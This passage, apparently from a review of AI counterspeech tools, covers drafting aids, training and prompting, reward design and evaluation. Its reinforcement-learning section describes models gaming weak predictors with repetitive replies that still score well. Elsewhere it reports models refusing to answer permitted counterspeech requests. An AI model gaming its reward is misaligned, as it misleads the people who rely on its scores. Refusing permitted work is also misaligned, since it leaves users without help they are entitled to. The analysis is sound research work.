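Huang and colleagues described three imaginary tools to their 15 creators. One was an AI that answered hateful comments by itself, another helped creators write replies, and the third invited bystanders to step in. Nearly all the creators found the independent AI strange. One predicted that haters would respond, "Hiding behind AI? Come say it yourself." Others thought it could be useful for mediating factual disputes neutrally or handling large numbers of comments.

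The creators liked the drafting tool best for heated situations, because it could calm them down while leaving the decision to them. They liked the human element in the third tool but feared that it would summon a mob. Some creators already invite pile-ons. One pins hateful comments so that followers can attack the commenter, hoping that the commenter will learn how it feels. Another objected that this kind of retaliation never ends.

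Ordinary users in Mun and colleagues' survey also wanted a tool that would reply as they would and fit their culture. All these groups are small or narrow, and the creators judged spoken descriptions rather than working software. None of the studies asked people who had received automated replies, or people a detector had flagged by mistake, how much contact they would accept.

### Leaving the posting to a person

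Drafting aids give most of these people what they asked for. Schmidt and Koch (2026) built one as a browser extension, described in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*. The user pastes in a hateful comment, types some ideas for a reply and says whether they belong to the group under attack. A language model then offers three replies. The user can edit one and copy it, but the extension never posts anything itself.

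Ten people wrote replies to three hateful posts each, first alone and then with the tool. Other participants rated the assisted replies as more empathetic (3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.11) and less toxic. But the raters barely agreed, and the writers had already practised on the same posts, so the tool may not explain the difference. The writers felt responsible for their replies. One said that the reply was "based on my idea", although the tool had written some of the sentences.

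Nine of the ten people were slower with the tool, and the average reply took 3.88 minutes, compared with 2.52 without it. Some also disliked the sympathy for the attacker in its replies. One responded to the phrase "I understand where you're coming from" by saying, "No, I don't understand." A better model might not fix this, because the designers had instructed the model to put their own guidelines, including empathy, above the user's wishes.

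*CounterQuill* (2024), a more elaborate aid, teaches users about hate speech and helps them analyse the post before they write a reply. In a test with 20 people, participants were more willing to post replies they wrote with *CounterQuill* than those they wrote with ChatGPT. Schmidt and Koch compared assisted with unassisted writing and found no such trend. With assistance, four people became more willing to post, two became less willing and four didn't change.

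The main advantage of these tools for preventing harassment is that somebody reads the flagged post before a reply goes out. If people rejected nine in ten of the detector's mistakes, the 9,900 wrong replies would fall to 990. However, answering all 19,400 flagged posts at 3.88 minutes each would take about 1,250 hours. Approving finished drafts at half a minute each would take about 160 hours, but people in a hurry are likely to approve mistakes. Obermaier and colleagues warn that people tend to trust AI recommendations even when they know AI makes errors.

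Requiring human approval also removes much of the benefit of automation. Creators told Huang and colleagues that they would still have to deal with every comment and might feel obliged to continue the argument. The person who posts the reply must still read the abuse and face any retaliation from the recipient.

Requiring users to approve each reply also doesn't limit how many replies a person receives. Normsy.ai, a non-profit tool that Bethencourt and colleagues describe, searches X for toxic posts, shows them to its users and drafts replies for them to choose from and edit. If a tool like this showed one post to 500 volunteers and each approved a single courteous reply, the post's author would get 500 replies, even though every volunteer had acted reasonably. To prevent that, the tool has to count how many replies a person has already received and stop offering the post once there are enough.

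## Training and prompting models to answer without aggression

Developers can influence a reply's tone by choosing the training examples, writing the prompt, steering the model's choice of words, rewarding good replies during training, or checking each reply before posting it. These methods all optimise something a computer can measure, such as similarity to expert replies or a low toxicity score, rather than directly optimising the reply's effect on readers.

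### Choosing and editing the training examples

A fine-tuned model imitates its examples, so the first precaution is to keep abuse out of them. Skipping this step can have bad results, as Cima and colleagues found when they trained Llama 2 on Reddit conversations. Developers can delete every pair whose reply a toxicity classifier flags, or pay experts to correct the replies. They can also drop a whole category of replies. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, removed humorous replies from an existing dataset because these tended to be vague or offensive.

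Deleting a training pair removes the hateful post along with the toxic reply, so the model can't learn to answer that post. *Optimus* (2025), a method for chatbots in general, keeps the post and replaces only the toxic reply, either with a canned sentence or with a new reply that a language model writes for that conversation. The canned sentence is safer, but a model trained on hundreds of copies of it will probably learn to give the same answer to everything.

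Models can produce more toxic replies even after learning from examples that experts have checked. In *Counterspeech Generation using Small Language Models*, Muhammad, Frenda and Abercrombie (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or a charity's own computer. They fine-tuned the models on pairs from CONAN and three related datasets, most of which experts had written or corrected. Average toxicity was 0.046 with instructions alone, 0.052 when the prompt included one example, 0.075 with 20 examples and 0.098 after fine-tuning.

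These scores are all low, but they rise with the amount of expert material the models received. Expert replies often name the group under attack and call the post racist, which could raise the score even when the reply isn't abusive. However, Muhammad and colleagues read some of the fine-tuned models' replies and thought people might find them hostile or confrontational.

Better data also can't teach a model which replies work, because these collections don't record how recipients reacted.

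### Prompts and default behaviour

Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, compared three prompts. The first asked only for a counter-narrative. The second told the model to act as a charity worker who counters hate speech, and the third added an instruction to be compassionate. Three models answered 5,003 posts from Fanton and colleagues' dataset and 2,000 tweets from a collection about hatred of women and immigrants. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier labelled hateful.

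| Model and posts | Plain request | Charity worker | Compassionate charity worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, dataset posts | 2.99% | 3.00% | 1.48% |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 0.56% | 0.65% | 0.46% |
| Command R, dataset posts | 5.61% | 4.79% | 2.22% |
| Command R, tweets | 3.04% | 1.54% | 1.25% |
| Llama 3.1, dataset posts | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
| Llama 3.1, tweets | 0.53% | 0.44% | 0.19% |

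Asking for compassion gave the lowest rate of flagged replies in every row, while the charity worker persona alone didn't lower the rate for GPT-4o mini. The true rates of abusive replies are probably lower, because many of the flagged replies only quoted or condemned the hateful post. This also weakens the evidence for the compassionate prompt, since its replies may have been flagged less often because they quoted less.

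Models from 2024 nearly always answer hate politely by default. Human ratings support this for the better small models. Muhammad and colleagues asked 54 people to rate replies that the models had written after seeing one example. The raters judged 1.5% of the replies from Google's Gemma 2 and 4.0% of those from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to be hostile or supportive of the hate speech.

The default reply is also long and hard to read. In Ngueajio and colleagues' test, plain requests produced replies averaging 44 to 74 words, compared with 25 for the human-written replies in the dataset. The models' replies generally required college-level reading, while the human ones suited readers in the eighth or ninth grade. A language model used to classify emotions labelled the machine replies mostly as care or approval and most of the human ones as neutral. Curiosity was common only in the human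 replies.

None of these tests includes a model from the second half of 2026. Newer models follow instructions better and would probably be at least as polite in a single reply, unless the prompt asked for a different tone. GPT-5, for example, wrote mocking replies for Civilbot when prompted to.

Models also sometimes do the wrong task. Command R occasionally replied to a sexist insult as if it were the person insulted, instead of writing counterspeech.

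### Steering each word

Steered generation changes the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word while it is writing. Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied it to counterspeech in *CounterGeDi*, using DialoGPT as the base model. Both the system and its base model are now history, but the method is easy to follow. For each candidate word w, the system calculates

P(w | text so far, civil) ∝ P_base(w | text so far) × P(civil | text so far and w)^ω.

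The first factor is the base model's probability for the word. The second is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text will count as civil if the word is added, raised to the power ω, a weight the developer chooses. The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model has generated "You are" and the next word can only be "stupid", with a probability of 0.6, or "mistaken", with a probability of 0.4. The classifier puts the chance that the text is civil at 0.1 with "stupid" and 0.9 with "mistaken". With a weight of 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives new probabilities of about 14% for "stupid" and 86% for "mistaken".

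| Weight | "stupid" | "mistaken" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |

A higher weight makes the insult rarer but never impossible. It also reduces the base model's influence, which can make the text less fluent or relevant.

Saha and colleagues estimated civility with a version of GPT-2 trained on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. This model estimates how likely the text would be as a toxic comment and as a non-toxic one, and the system compares the two estimates. They built similar classifiers for politeness and four emotions.

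Steering away from toxicity with a weight of 1 raised the average non-toxicity score (1 is best) from 0.64 to 0.68 for a model trained on CONAN. For models trained on crowd workers' replies, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 on Reddit posts and from 0.81 to 0.85 on Gab posts. Steering toward politeness had a larger effect, raising politeness scores by about 15% to 19%.

The gains in non-toxicity were small partly because the toxicity classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.60 when the others all scored above 0.9. When Saha and colleagues steered for non-toxicity, politeness and an emotion at the same time, removing the toxicity classifier barely changed the toxicity results, so the other classifiers were probably producing most of the gain.

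The system also let the base model write the first ten tokens of each reply without steering, to give the classifiers some text to work with, so a reply could still open with a short insult.

Steering a model's tone doesn't ensure that its reply opposes the post. A model steered towards joy answered a post containing a slur for disabled people with "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather". The method also requires the probabilities of all the candidate words, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

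### Rewarding a predicted outcome

In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, Lingzi Hong and colleagues tried to optimise the conversation that follows a reply, because even a civil reply can provoke hostility. They trained two predictors on conversations from 39 Reddit communities. Each takes a hateful comment and a reply to it as input. One predicts whether low, medium or high incivility will follow, based on Yu and colleagues' conversation score. The other predicts whether the person who posted the hateful comment will return with hate, return without hate or stay away.

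They then steered the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 towards low incivility or a return without hate in four ways:

- They described the desired outcome in the prompt.
- They generated five or ten replies to each comment and kept the one with the best prediction.
- They fine-tuned the model on real Reddit replies that the desired outcome had followed, and separately on existing counterspeech datasets.
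- They used reinforcement learning, with the predictions as the reward.

In reinforcement learning, a prediction of low incivility earned 2 points, medium 1 and high 0. In separate runs, a predicted return without hate earned 2 points, no return 1 and a hateful return 0. The full reward was

R = r − β × KL,

where r is the number of points and KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The constant β sets the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

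The researchers tested every method on the same 2,843 comment-reply pairs from Qian and colleagues' Reddit dataset. They used the predictors to grade the results as well.

| Method | Predicted low incivility | Predicted return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% |
| Prompt asking for low incivility | 54% | 49% |
| Same prompt, best of ten for low incivility | 86% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% |
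| Fine-tuning on replies before civil conversations | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning for low incivility | 77% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning for return without hate | 67% | 62% |
| Crowd workers' own replies | 27% | 37% |

Two graduate assistants then read 50 replies from each of three methods without knowing which method had produced each one. They thought 80% of the replies from the CONAN-trained model would be effective, compared with 72% from reinforcement learning and 54% from choosing the best of ten. The incivility predictor had ranked these methods in the opposite order.

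The assistants found 88% of the best-of-ten replies relevant but only half of them suitable for the conversation. Some were essays or letters, including one that began with a title and "Hello fellow Redditors". The assistants could only guess how effective the replies would be, and at first they agreed on only 64% of them. Hong and colleagues thought posting the replies was arguably unethical, so they had no real reactions to settle the disagreement.

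### How a model can satisfy the predictor without calming anyone

Both predictors had an F1 score of only 0.46. When the first one predicted low incivility for a real conversation, it was right 32% of the time. Low-incivility conversations probably made up about a quarter of the test set, so this is only slightly better than chance. Hong and colleagues defend the predictors by citing an earlier study, in which similar models identified which of two replies led to the more civil conversation with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.75. That result supports using the predictors to rank replies, but it doesn't make the 86% forecast believable.

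The predictors also learned from correlations, so a reply's wording may reflect a thread's mood without having caused it, as with the ReEco data. A model rewarded for such wording will write replies typical of calm threads in angry ones, where they may not reduce hostility.

Choosing the best of several replies raises the score even if the predictor's labels are random. With the plain prompt, the predictor labeled 23% of replies "low incivility". If each of ten replies had an independent 23% chance of that label, at least one would get it 93% of the time (1 − 0.77¹⁰). The actual figure with ten tries was 69%, presumably because replies to the same comment resemble each other. The rise from 23% to 69% can therefore happen without any improvement in how the model writes.

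Reinforcement learning goes further by training the model to produce whatever scores well. In one run, Hong and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned on the crowd workers' replies and rewarded it for low incivility. Its replies ended up with almost no variety and used only words found in the crowd workers' replies. Yet the predicted share of civil conversations rose from 11% to 30%, and its replies scored higher than the human ones on an automatic measure of text quality (0.80 compared with 0.74). Nearly identical replies can't suit thousands of different comments, but the predictor scores each reply separately, so it can't detect the repetition.

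Developers could reduce this problem by grading replies with a different predictor from the one used in training. That would expose some replies that scored well only because of the first predictor's errors, but two predictors trained on the same kind of Reddit data could share those errors.

### Rewarding civility and good arguments

Hengle and colleagues' system, CoARL, rewards qualities of the reply instead of a predicted reaction. They first trained Google's Flan-T5 to explain offensive statements, including whom each one targets and how it might make them feel. They then trained it on 9,532 replies of four types (informative, questioning, denouncing and positive). In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

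r = ⅓ × [(1 − PC) / 2 + AQ + (1 − T)].

PC ranges from −1 for a reply that opposes the post to 1 for one that supports it. AQ is the quality of the argument and T is its toxicity, both scored from 0 to 1. Three classifiers produce these scores.

Averaging the scores lets a good argument make up for an insult. For example, a reply that opposes the post completely (PC = −1), argues well (AQ = 0.8) and insults the post's author (T = 0.6) gets a reward of (1 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.733. A politer, vaguer reply with PC = −0.4, AQ = 0.5 and T = 0.02 gets (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.98) / 3 = 0.727, so the abusive reply scores slightly higher. These figures are invented, but any simple average allows high scores to offset toxicity in this way. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any reply above a toxicity limit.

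Hengle and colleagues say this reward optimises effectiveness and non-toxicity, but by effectiveness they mean opposing the post and arguing well. The argument score doesn't take the post into account, so a good argument about something else would get full marks for quality. CoARL improved on earlier systems by about 3 points in writing the requested type of reply and about 4 points in argument quality.

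CoARL looks only slightly more civil than a newer model that is simply prompted. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) measured an average toxicity of 0.019 for CoARL and 0.022 for the prompted model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Preference training replaces the reward formula with comparisons. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer collects pairs of replies to the same post and marks the better one. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, explains that DPO needs no separate reward model, because it treats the choice between the two replies as a classification problem. For a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, training minimises

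−log σ(β × [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))]).

Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives to reply a, π₀(a) is the probability the original model gives it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each reply. Moderators who already approve or reject drafts could supply these labels in their normal work.

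*Optimus* uses its repaired data this way, with each replacement as the preferred reply and the toxic original as the rejected one. A developer could do the same with the toxic fifth of Cima and colleagues' Reddit conversations, but the model would learn only to avoid toxic replies, not to oppose the post. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 system by Sahil Wadhwa and colleagues that applied DPO directly to counterspeech in several languages.

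### The cost of caution

A model trained or instructed to avoid harm may refuse to answer hate. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 returned nothing for 17% of the comments when given a plain prompt, and for 8% when prompted for a reply that would keep the conversation civil. Later models refused less often, though small ones still sometimes refused. In Muhammad and colleagues' test, the two Llama 3.2 models refused 10.1% and 4.5% of the time, with sentences like "I cannot generate harmful content". Ngueajio and colleagues found no refusals from GPT-4o mini or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Command R refused to answer fewer than 1% of the tweets.

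A refusal can also look like counterspeech. After reinforcement learning, Llama 2 answered an insult to a journalist's article with "I apologize, but I cannot engage in discussions that use derogatory language". The assistants marked this reply down, but a toxicity filter would probably have let it through.

Caution can also weaken a reply's argument. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral that apparently had no safety training. The model answered 227 posts from a white supremacist forum with and without a short safety instruction, which began "Always assist with care, respect, and truth". Seventeen volunteers rated 285 pairs of post and reply from 1 to 5.

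The safety instruction made the replies less cogent without making them noticeably safer. Cogency, meaning the amount and logic of the supporting arguments, averaged 3.04 with the instruction and 3.38 without it (p = 0.017). OpenAI's moderation tool gave both sets nearly the same safety score, 0.989 with the instruction and 0.985 without. The volunteers also found both sets about equally polite and suitable.

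Replies generated with the safety instruction relied more on stock phrases like "let's embrace" and "it is crucial to". One post claimed that aid would never civilise Black people. With the instruction, the model called the statement harmful and unethical and appealed for "a more just and equitable society". Without it, the model said that science doesn't support the claim and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. The overall difference was moderate, since 41% of the stock phrases came from replies generated without the instruction.

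The evidence on cogency is also modest. The volunteers rated four qualities, and the cogency result (p = 0.017) would not be significant after a simple correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The experiment tested one safety instruction on one old model, so it can't show whether safety training has the same effect.

Removing such protections altogether would be reckless. When Bonaldi and colleagues gave the unprotected model 113 prompts that invited harm, including requests for offensive replies to people who said they were gay, it gave unsafe answers to 64. The model was polite in the main experiment because the researchers had asked it for counterspeech.

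More specific instructions may restore some of the lost argumentative strength. When the cautious model was instructed to attack the stereotype behind the post, the cogency of its replies rose from 2.78 to 3.27. A reply to "Immigrants are leeches" would then address the belief that immigrants take without giving, rather than condemn the wording.

### Giving the model evidence

A model can rely less on stock phrases when it is given relevant facts. For *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) collected 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. For each hateful post, their system finds the three most relevant paragraphs, uses a language model to summarise them, and then prompts for a reply of at most two sentences.

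Damo and colleagues asked 26 people to rate replies to ten posts on a scale from 1 to 3. With retrieved evidence, GPT-4o mini's average rating rose from 1.89 to 2.41 for factual content and from 2.32 to 2.55 for strength of argument. The rating for fluent, inoffensive wording hardly changed (2.72 and 2.75). OpenAI's moderation tool gave the replies that used evidence a slightly lower safety score (0.982 instead of 0.993). The researchers attribute this to occasional irrelevant material in the retrieved text. Human rights reports also describe abuse, so a reply that draws on them may contain words that lower the score.

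Raters who belonged to at least one of the groups under attack considered 43% of the replies without evidence effective, compared with 53% among other raters. With evidence, the figures rose to 68% and 71%. The sample is too small to prove a general difference, but the possible difference matters for preference training because a model trained mainly on outsiders' comparisons will learn what outsiders find convincing.

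Nath and colleagues' system, FIRE, uses two copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, neither of which needs fine-tuning. The first copy sorts the post into one of five categories: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanising language, or an opinion or insult with no factual claim. For posts in the first three categories, it also writes a web search query. The second copy writes the reply using the search results and similar examples from a dataset.

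FIRE's average toxicity was 0.016, compared with 0.018 for the best of the other systems. Nath and colleagues call this an 11% reduction, but the absolute difference is 0.002. Without the web search, the score was 0.017, so the evidence it retrieved had almost no effect on tone.

The search had a larger effect on factuality. A classifier checked whether each reply agreed with a set of reference facts, and FIRE scored 0.969 with the search and 0.832 without it. The best of the other systems scored 0.810, but FIRE had the advantage of looking facts up. Thirty people compared the replies and found FIRE's arguments more effective than those of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in 93% of cases. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the replies might escalate a conflict.

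### Checking replies before posting

As a last safeguard, the developer can check each reply just before the system posts it, either by setting a toxicity limit and having the model try again whenever a reply exceeds it, or by using an LLM judge. This selects for whatever the check measures, so a check for tone alone will approve polite agreement with hate. The smallest model in Muhammad and colleagues' study had an average toxicity score of only 0.114, but people judged 37% of its replies supportive of the hate speech. The raters often disagreed with each other, but that alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

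Checking each requirement separately, rather than averaging the scores, would catch more of these failures. CoARL's stance classifier could reject any reply that doesn't oppose the post, instead of counting for a third of an average score. A search for common phrases, which Ngueajio and colleagues used, can detect refusals, and a length limit would block essays. Tone is the hardest to check, because a strict limit on aggressive language would also block replies that quote a post to condemn it.

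A model can rewrite a flagged reply so that it doesn't have to be discarded, but the new version may lose the argument along with the rude word. For example, "You call people 'leeches' so that nobody will ask whether it's true. They pay tax" could become "I understand your concerns, but let's be respectful." After rewriting, the system should therefore check again that the reply opposes the abuse.

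A human reviewer can correct a generated reply's tone and keep its argument. Saha, Hong, Bonaldi and their colleagues all intended their systems to draft replies for human counterspeakers or moderators to review. The editing can be substantial even when the model is given evidence. Damo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini in which experts frequently had to edit such replies before they met the required standard.

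## How to test a counterspeech system

No single test can detect every way a reply fails. A developer can check the text of a reply for abusive wording before publishing anything, but can detect escalation and backfire only by comparing people who got a reply with people who got none.

| Failure | Most useful test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive tone | People read the replies, with a classifier or LLM judge to pick out suspects | Insults too rare to turn up in the sample |
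| Polite agreement with the hate, or a refusal | A separate check that the reply opposes the post | Opposition that is feeble or factually wrong |
| Misread sarcasm | Readers say what they think the writer believes | Recipients who read it differently from paid readers |
| Harm to the target | Members of the attacked group review the replies | Disagreement within the group |
| Escalation | A randomised trial that records the whole conversation | Hostility that moves to another thread |
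| Backfire | A randomised trial that follows the recipient's account | Small effects, and posts on other platforms |
| Harassment | A dry run that counts replies per person | Replies from other bots and from volunteers |

In a dry run, the system processes a week of past posts and stores the replies it would have sent. The developer can then count how many would have gone to the same person and how many would have answered posts that contained no hate.

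### Word-overlap scores

The oldest automatic scores compare a generated reply with one a person wrote for the same post. BLEU counts how many of the generated words and short phrases also appear in the human reply. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order. BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, so "salary" can match "wages".

BLEU and ROUGE score a text by how much of its wording matches a human-written reference. Researchers designed BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, where good answers tend to resemble each other, but good counterspeech varies much more. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) gives the example of a post claiming that Muslims have nothing useful to contribute. One expert's reply lists money, knowledge and food, while another's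 describes the Muslim who made the writer's surgery possible. Each would score badly with the other as the reference. A terrible reply can also score well. If the human reply is "Immigrants with jobs pay income tax", then "Immigrants with jobs never pay income tax" contains all six of its words in the same order.

Overlap scores match human judgement poorly. In *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had five experts rate 7,926 generated replies. The average correlation between their ratings and the overlap scores, including BERTScore, ranged from −0.07 to 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

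Lorenzo Cima and colleagues found the same problem when they compared whole systems in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They ranked seven versions of their model by a combination of seven automatic scores, four of which used ROUGE. Two groups of people also rated the versions. The first group saw only the toxic comment and the reply, while the second also saw the conversation and a summary of the comment's author. The automatic ranking correlated at −0.05 with the first group's ranking and −0.43 with the second's. The two groups' rankings correlated at 0.62.

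Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven versions, the automatic ranking put 10 in the same order as the first group did, and only 6 in the same order as the second. The two human groups agreed on 17. The automatic ranking's correlation with the second group's was −0.43, but with so few versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 24% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the automatic scores tend to reverse human rankings. Even so, a developer who used them to choose a version would have done no better than by choosing at random.

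Two of the scores had obvious flaws. The "relevance" score measured how many words a reply shared with the toxic comment, so repeating the comment raised the score. The "adaptation" score measured how far a version's replies differed from the base model's, so any difference counted as an improvement, even when the reply made no sense.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is an easy way to detect swearing and open insults, but it is a poor measure of tone in general. In CSEval, scores from Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, had a correlation of only 0.22 with experts' ratings of aggressiveness.

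Google's Perspective has had a larger influence on this research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Perspective scores a reply without the post it answers, and it has labelled counterspeech as hateful. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scores only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit. A 70-word reply usually fits, but an insult at the end of a long reply would not be scored.

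Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a text on a real platform has a 50% chance of being toxic. Researchers have used cut-offs such as 0.5 and 0.7, often without reporting which.

A test should use a different classifier from the one in the system's filter. If the filter blocks every reply that scores above 0.5 for toxicity, a test with the same classifier and cut-off will find no toxic replies, even if some contain insults the classifier fails to recognise.

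Even a perfect toxicity filter would miss many failed replies. In the worst of the seven versions that Cima and colleagues examined closely, 11 of 128 replies were toxic and 116 had no moderating message. If all 11 toxic replies were among those 116, removing them would leave 117 replies, and 105 of these (90%) would have no moderating message. Some of those 105 might be sound factual corrections, but others wouldn't oppose the comment at all.

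### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will close Perspective, its tool for scoring toxicity, after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. From January, nobody will be able to check published Perspective scores, including Cima and colleagues' toxicity results, or measure new systems in the same way.

Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed. If one paper reports an average toxicity score of 0.10 and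 a later one reports 0.05, the drop may be due to a change in the classifier.

Perspective users have until the end of December to score their stored replies with both Perspective and its replacement, and to record the date and cut-off. The two sets of scores will show how the old scale relates to the new one. Those who miss the deadline can use the scores Hartmann and colleagues released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. That release contains only identifiers and scores, so users have to find the texts themselves, and some may no longer be available.

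None of the replacements for Perspective is ideal. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it uses the same broad definition of toxicity, and it covers seven languages compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma classify text according to a written policy, so a developer could specify the difference between condemning a claim and demeaning a person, but each change to the policy's wording creates a new measure. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable parameters, recording the version, and adding human labels where possible.

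### Classifiers made for counterspeech

Classifiers trained on counterspeech can assess more than rudeness, but they may fail on replies unlike their training examples. Damo and colleagues trained one on their fairness scale, which covers swearing and personal attacks, and on five other qualities. Its average F1 score was 0.96 when the training and test sets both mixed expert and Twitter replies. When it was trained on expert replies and tested on Twitter replies, the average fell to 0.66, and the F1 score for fairness fell from 0.95 to 0.38. The experts were nearly always polite, so the training data contained few examples of rudeness.

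A high F1 score doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rank models correctly. Zheng, Ross and Magdy tested this with replies from six language models in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (2026). For each quality, such as empathy, two experts judged 100 replies per model, and the researchers compared the experts' ranking of the models with the classifier's. The empathy classifier had an F1 score of 0.81, but its ranking had no significant correlation with the experts'. The classifier for pointing out hypocrisy had the lowest F1 score, 0.64, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts'.

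The classifier for the replier's attitude to the hateful author (positive, neutral or antagonistic) also failed this test, although it is the one closest to measuring aggression. With only six models, a classifier could fail by chance, so such classifiers need more testing before anyone rules them out. A classifier that passes can be used to choose between models, but it may still miss the one abusive reply in a thousand, because missing it barely affects the ranking.

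### LLM judges

An LLM judge follows written instructions, so it doesn't need a human reply for comparison. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, had several models give one to five stars for each of five qualities:

- how specific the arguments are;
- how clearly the reply opposes the post;
- how closely it relates to the post;
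- how toxic it is;
- how well written it is.

Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test rated 180 pairs of post and reply, as did GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open model. The correlation with the workers' average scores was 0.82 for Vicuna and 0.81 for GPT-4.

Grading each quality separately corrected some of the judges' mistakes. One reply to an attack on immigrants appealed to diversity and basic rights, and the workers gave it four stars overall. Vicuna gave it one star for not being respectful. When Vicuna graded each quality separately, it gave the reply top marks for tone and opposition and one star for specificity, which was a fair criticism.

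The figure of 0.82 probably makes the judge look better than it is. The replies came from three models of very different quality, including an old one that was often incoherent, so a judge could agree with people largely by distinguishing the good models from the bad. For ChatGPT's replies alone, the workers' scores varied too little for a correlation to be meaningful. Developers who test a current model have the same difficulty, because nearly all its replies are acceptable and the judge has to find the few that aren't.

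Hengle and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft and improve the judge's instructions. GPT-4 first drafted several sets of grading steps from examples that experts had rated. The researchers tried each set on other rated replies and kept the sets whose scores agreed best with the experts' ratings. They then showed GPT-4 the three replies on which it had disagreed most with the experts and asked it to revise the steps. The table gives the resulting correlations with the experts' ratings.

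| Quality | GPT-4, simple instructions | GPT-4, improved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the post | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Coherence of the argument | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Fitness for use without editing | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Aggressiveness had the lowest correlation in both columns, so the judge was weakest on the quality that matters most for preventing abuse. This may be partly because the definition covers "intensity of disagreement" as well as abusive language and personal attacks. A blunt "That's false" could therefore count as somewhat aggressive. A developer should ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether the reply demeans, insults or threatens anyone.

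Zubiaga and colleagues used JudgeLM, an open model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, to compare replies in pairs instead of grading each one separately. JudgeLM scored two replies to the same post, and the system that produced the better one got a point. In a tie, each system got half a point. Comparing n systems on h posts takes h × n(n − 1) / 2 comparisons, so nine sets of replies (eight from models and one from experts) to 20 posts required 720. Three people also judged these 720 pairs.

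The reported correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking is 0.88, but it seems to depend on a mistake. The published table of the judge's ranking lists the experts' replies third, although their score of 8.98 would put them sixth. Moving them to sixth lowers the correlation to 0.70. The human ranking placed the experts' replies second, so the judge rated them much too low.

Zubiaga and colleagues offer two explanations. The judge favoured long, detailed replies, while people preferred the experts' short, direct ones. It also couldn't distinguish facts from invented claims, so it rewarded replies that looked well informed. It gave high scores to refusals that began with an apology too, perhaps because ChatGPT often answers that way. A developer who relied on such a judge could choose a long-winded system that makes up statistics and sometimes refuses to answer.

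Language models used as judges may also give higher scores to writing like their own. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-4 often scored Vicuna's replies lower than people did, and suspected this bias. They also found that ChatGPT tended to give three or four stars to replies that people had rated very high or very low, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to catch rare abusive replies.

All of these judges are now several generations old. A current model would probably misread fewer replies, but it could still favor longer replies or ones written in its own style. The developer can test the judge by having people grade a few hundred replies that deliberately include insults, refusals and false claims, then counting how many of each the judge detects. Using a judge from a different company than the model that writes the replies also helps.

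### Ratings by ordinary readers

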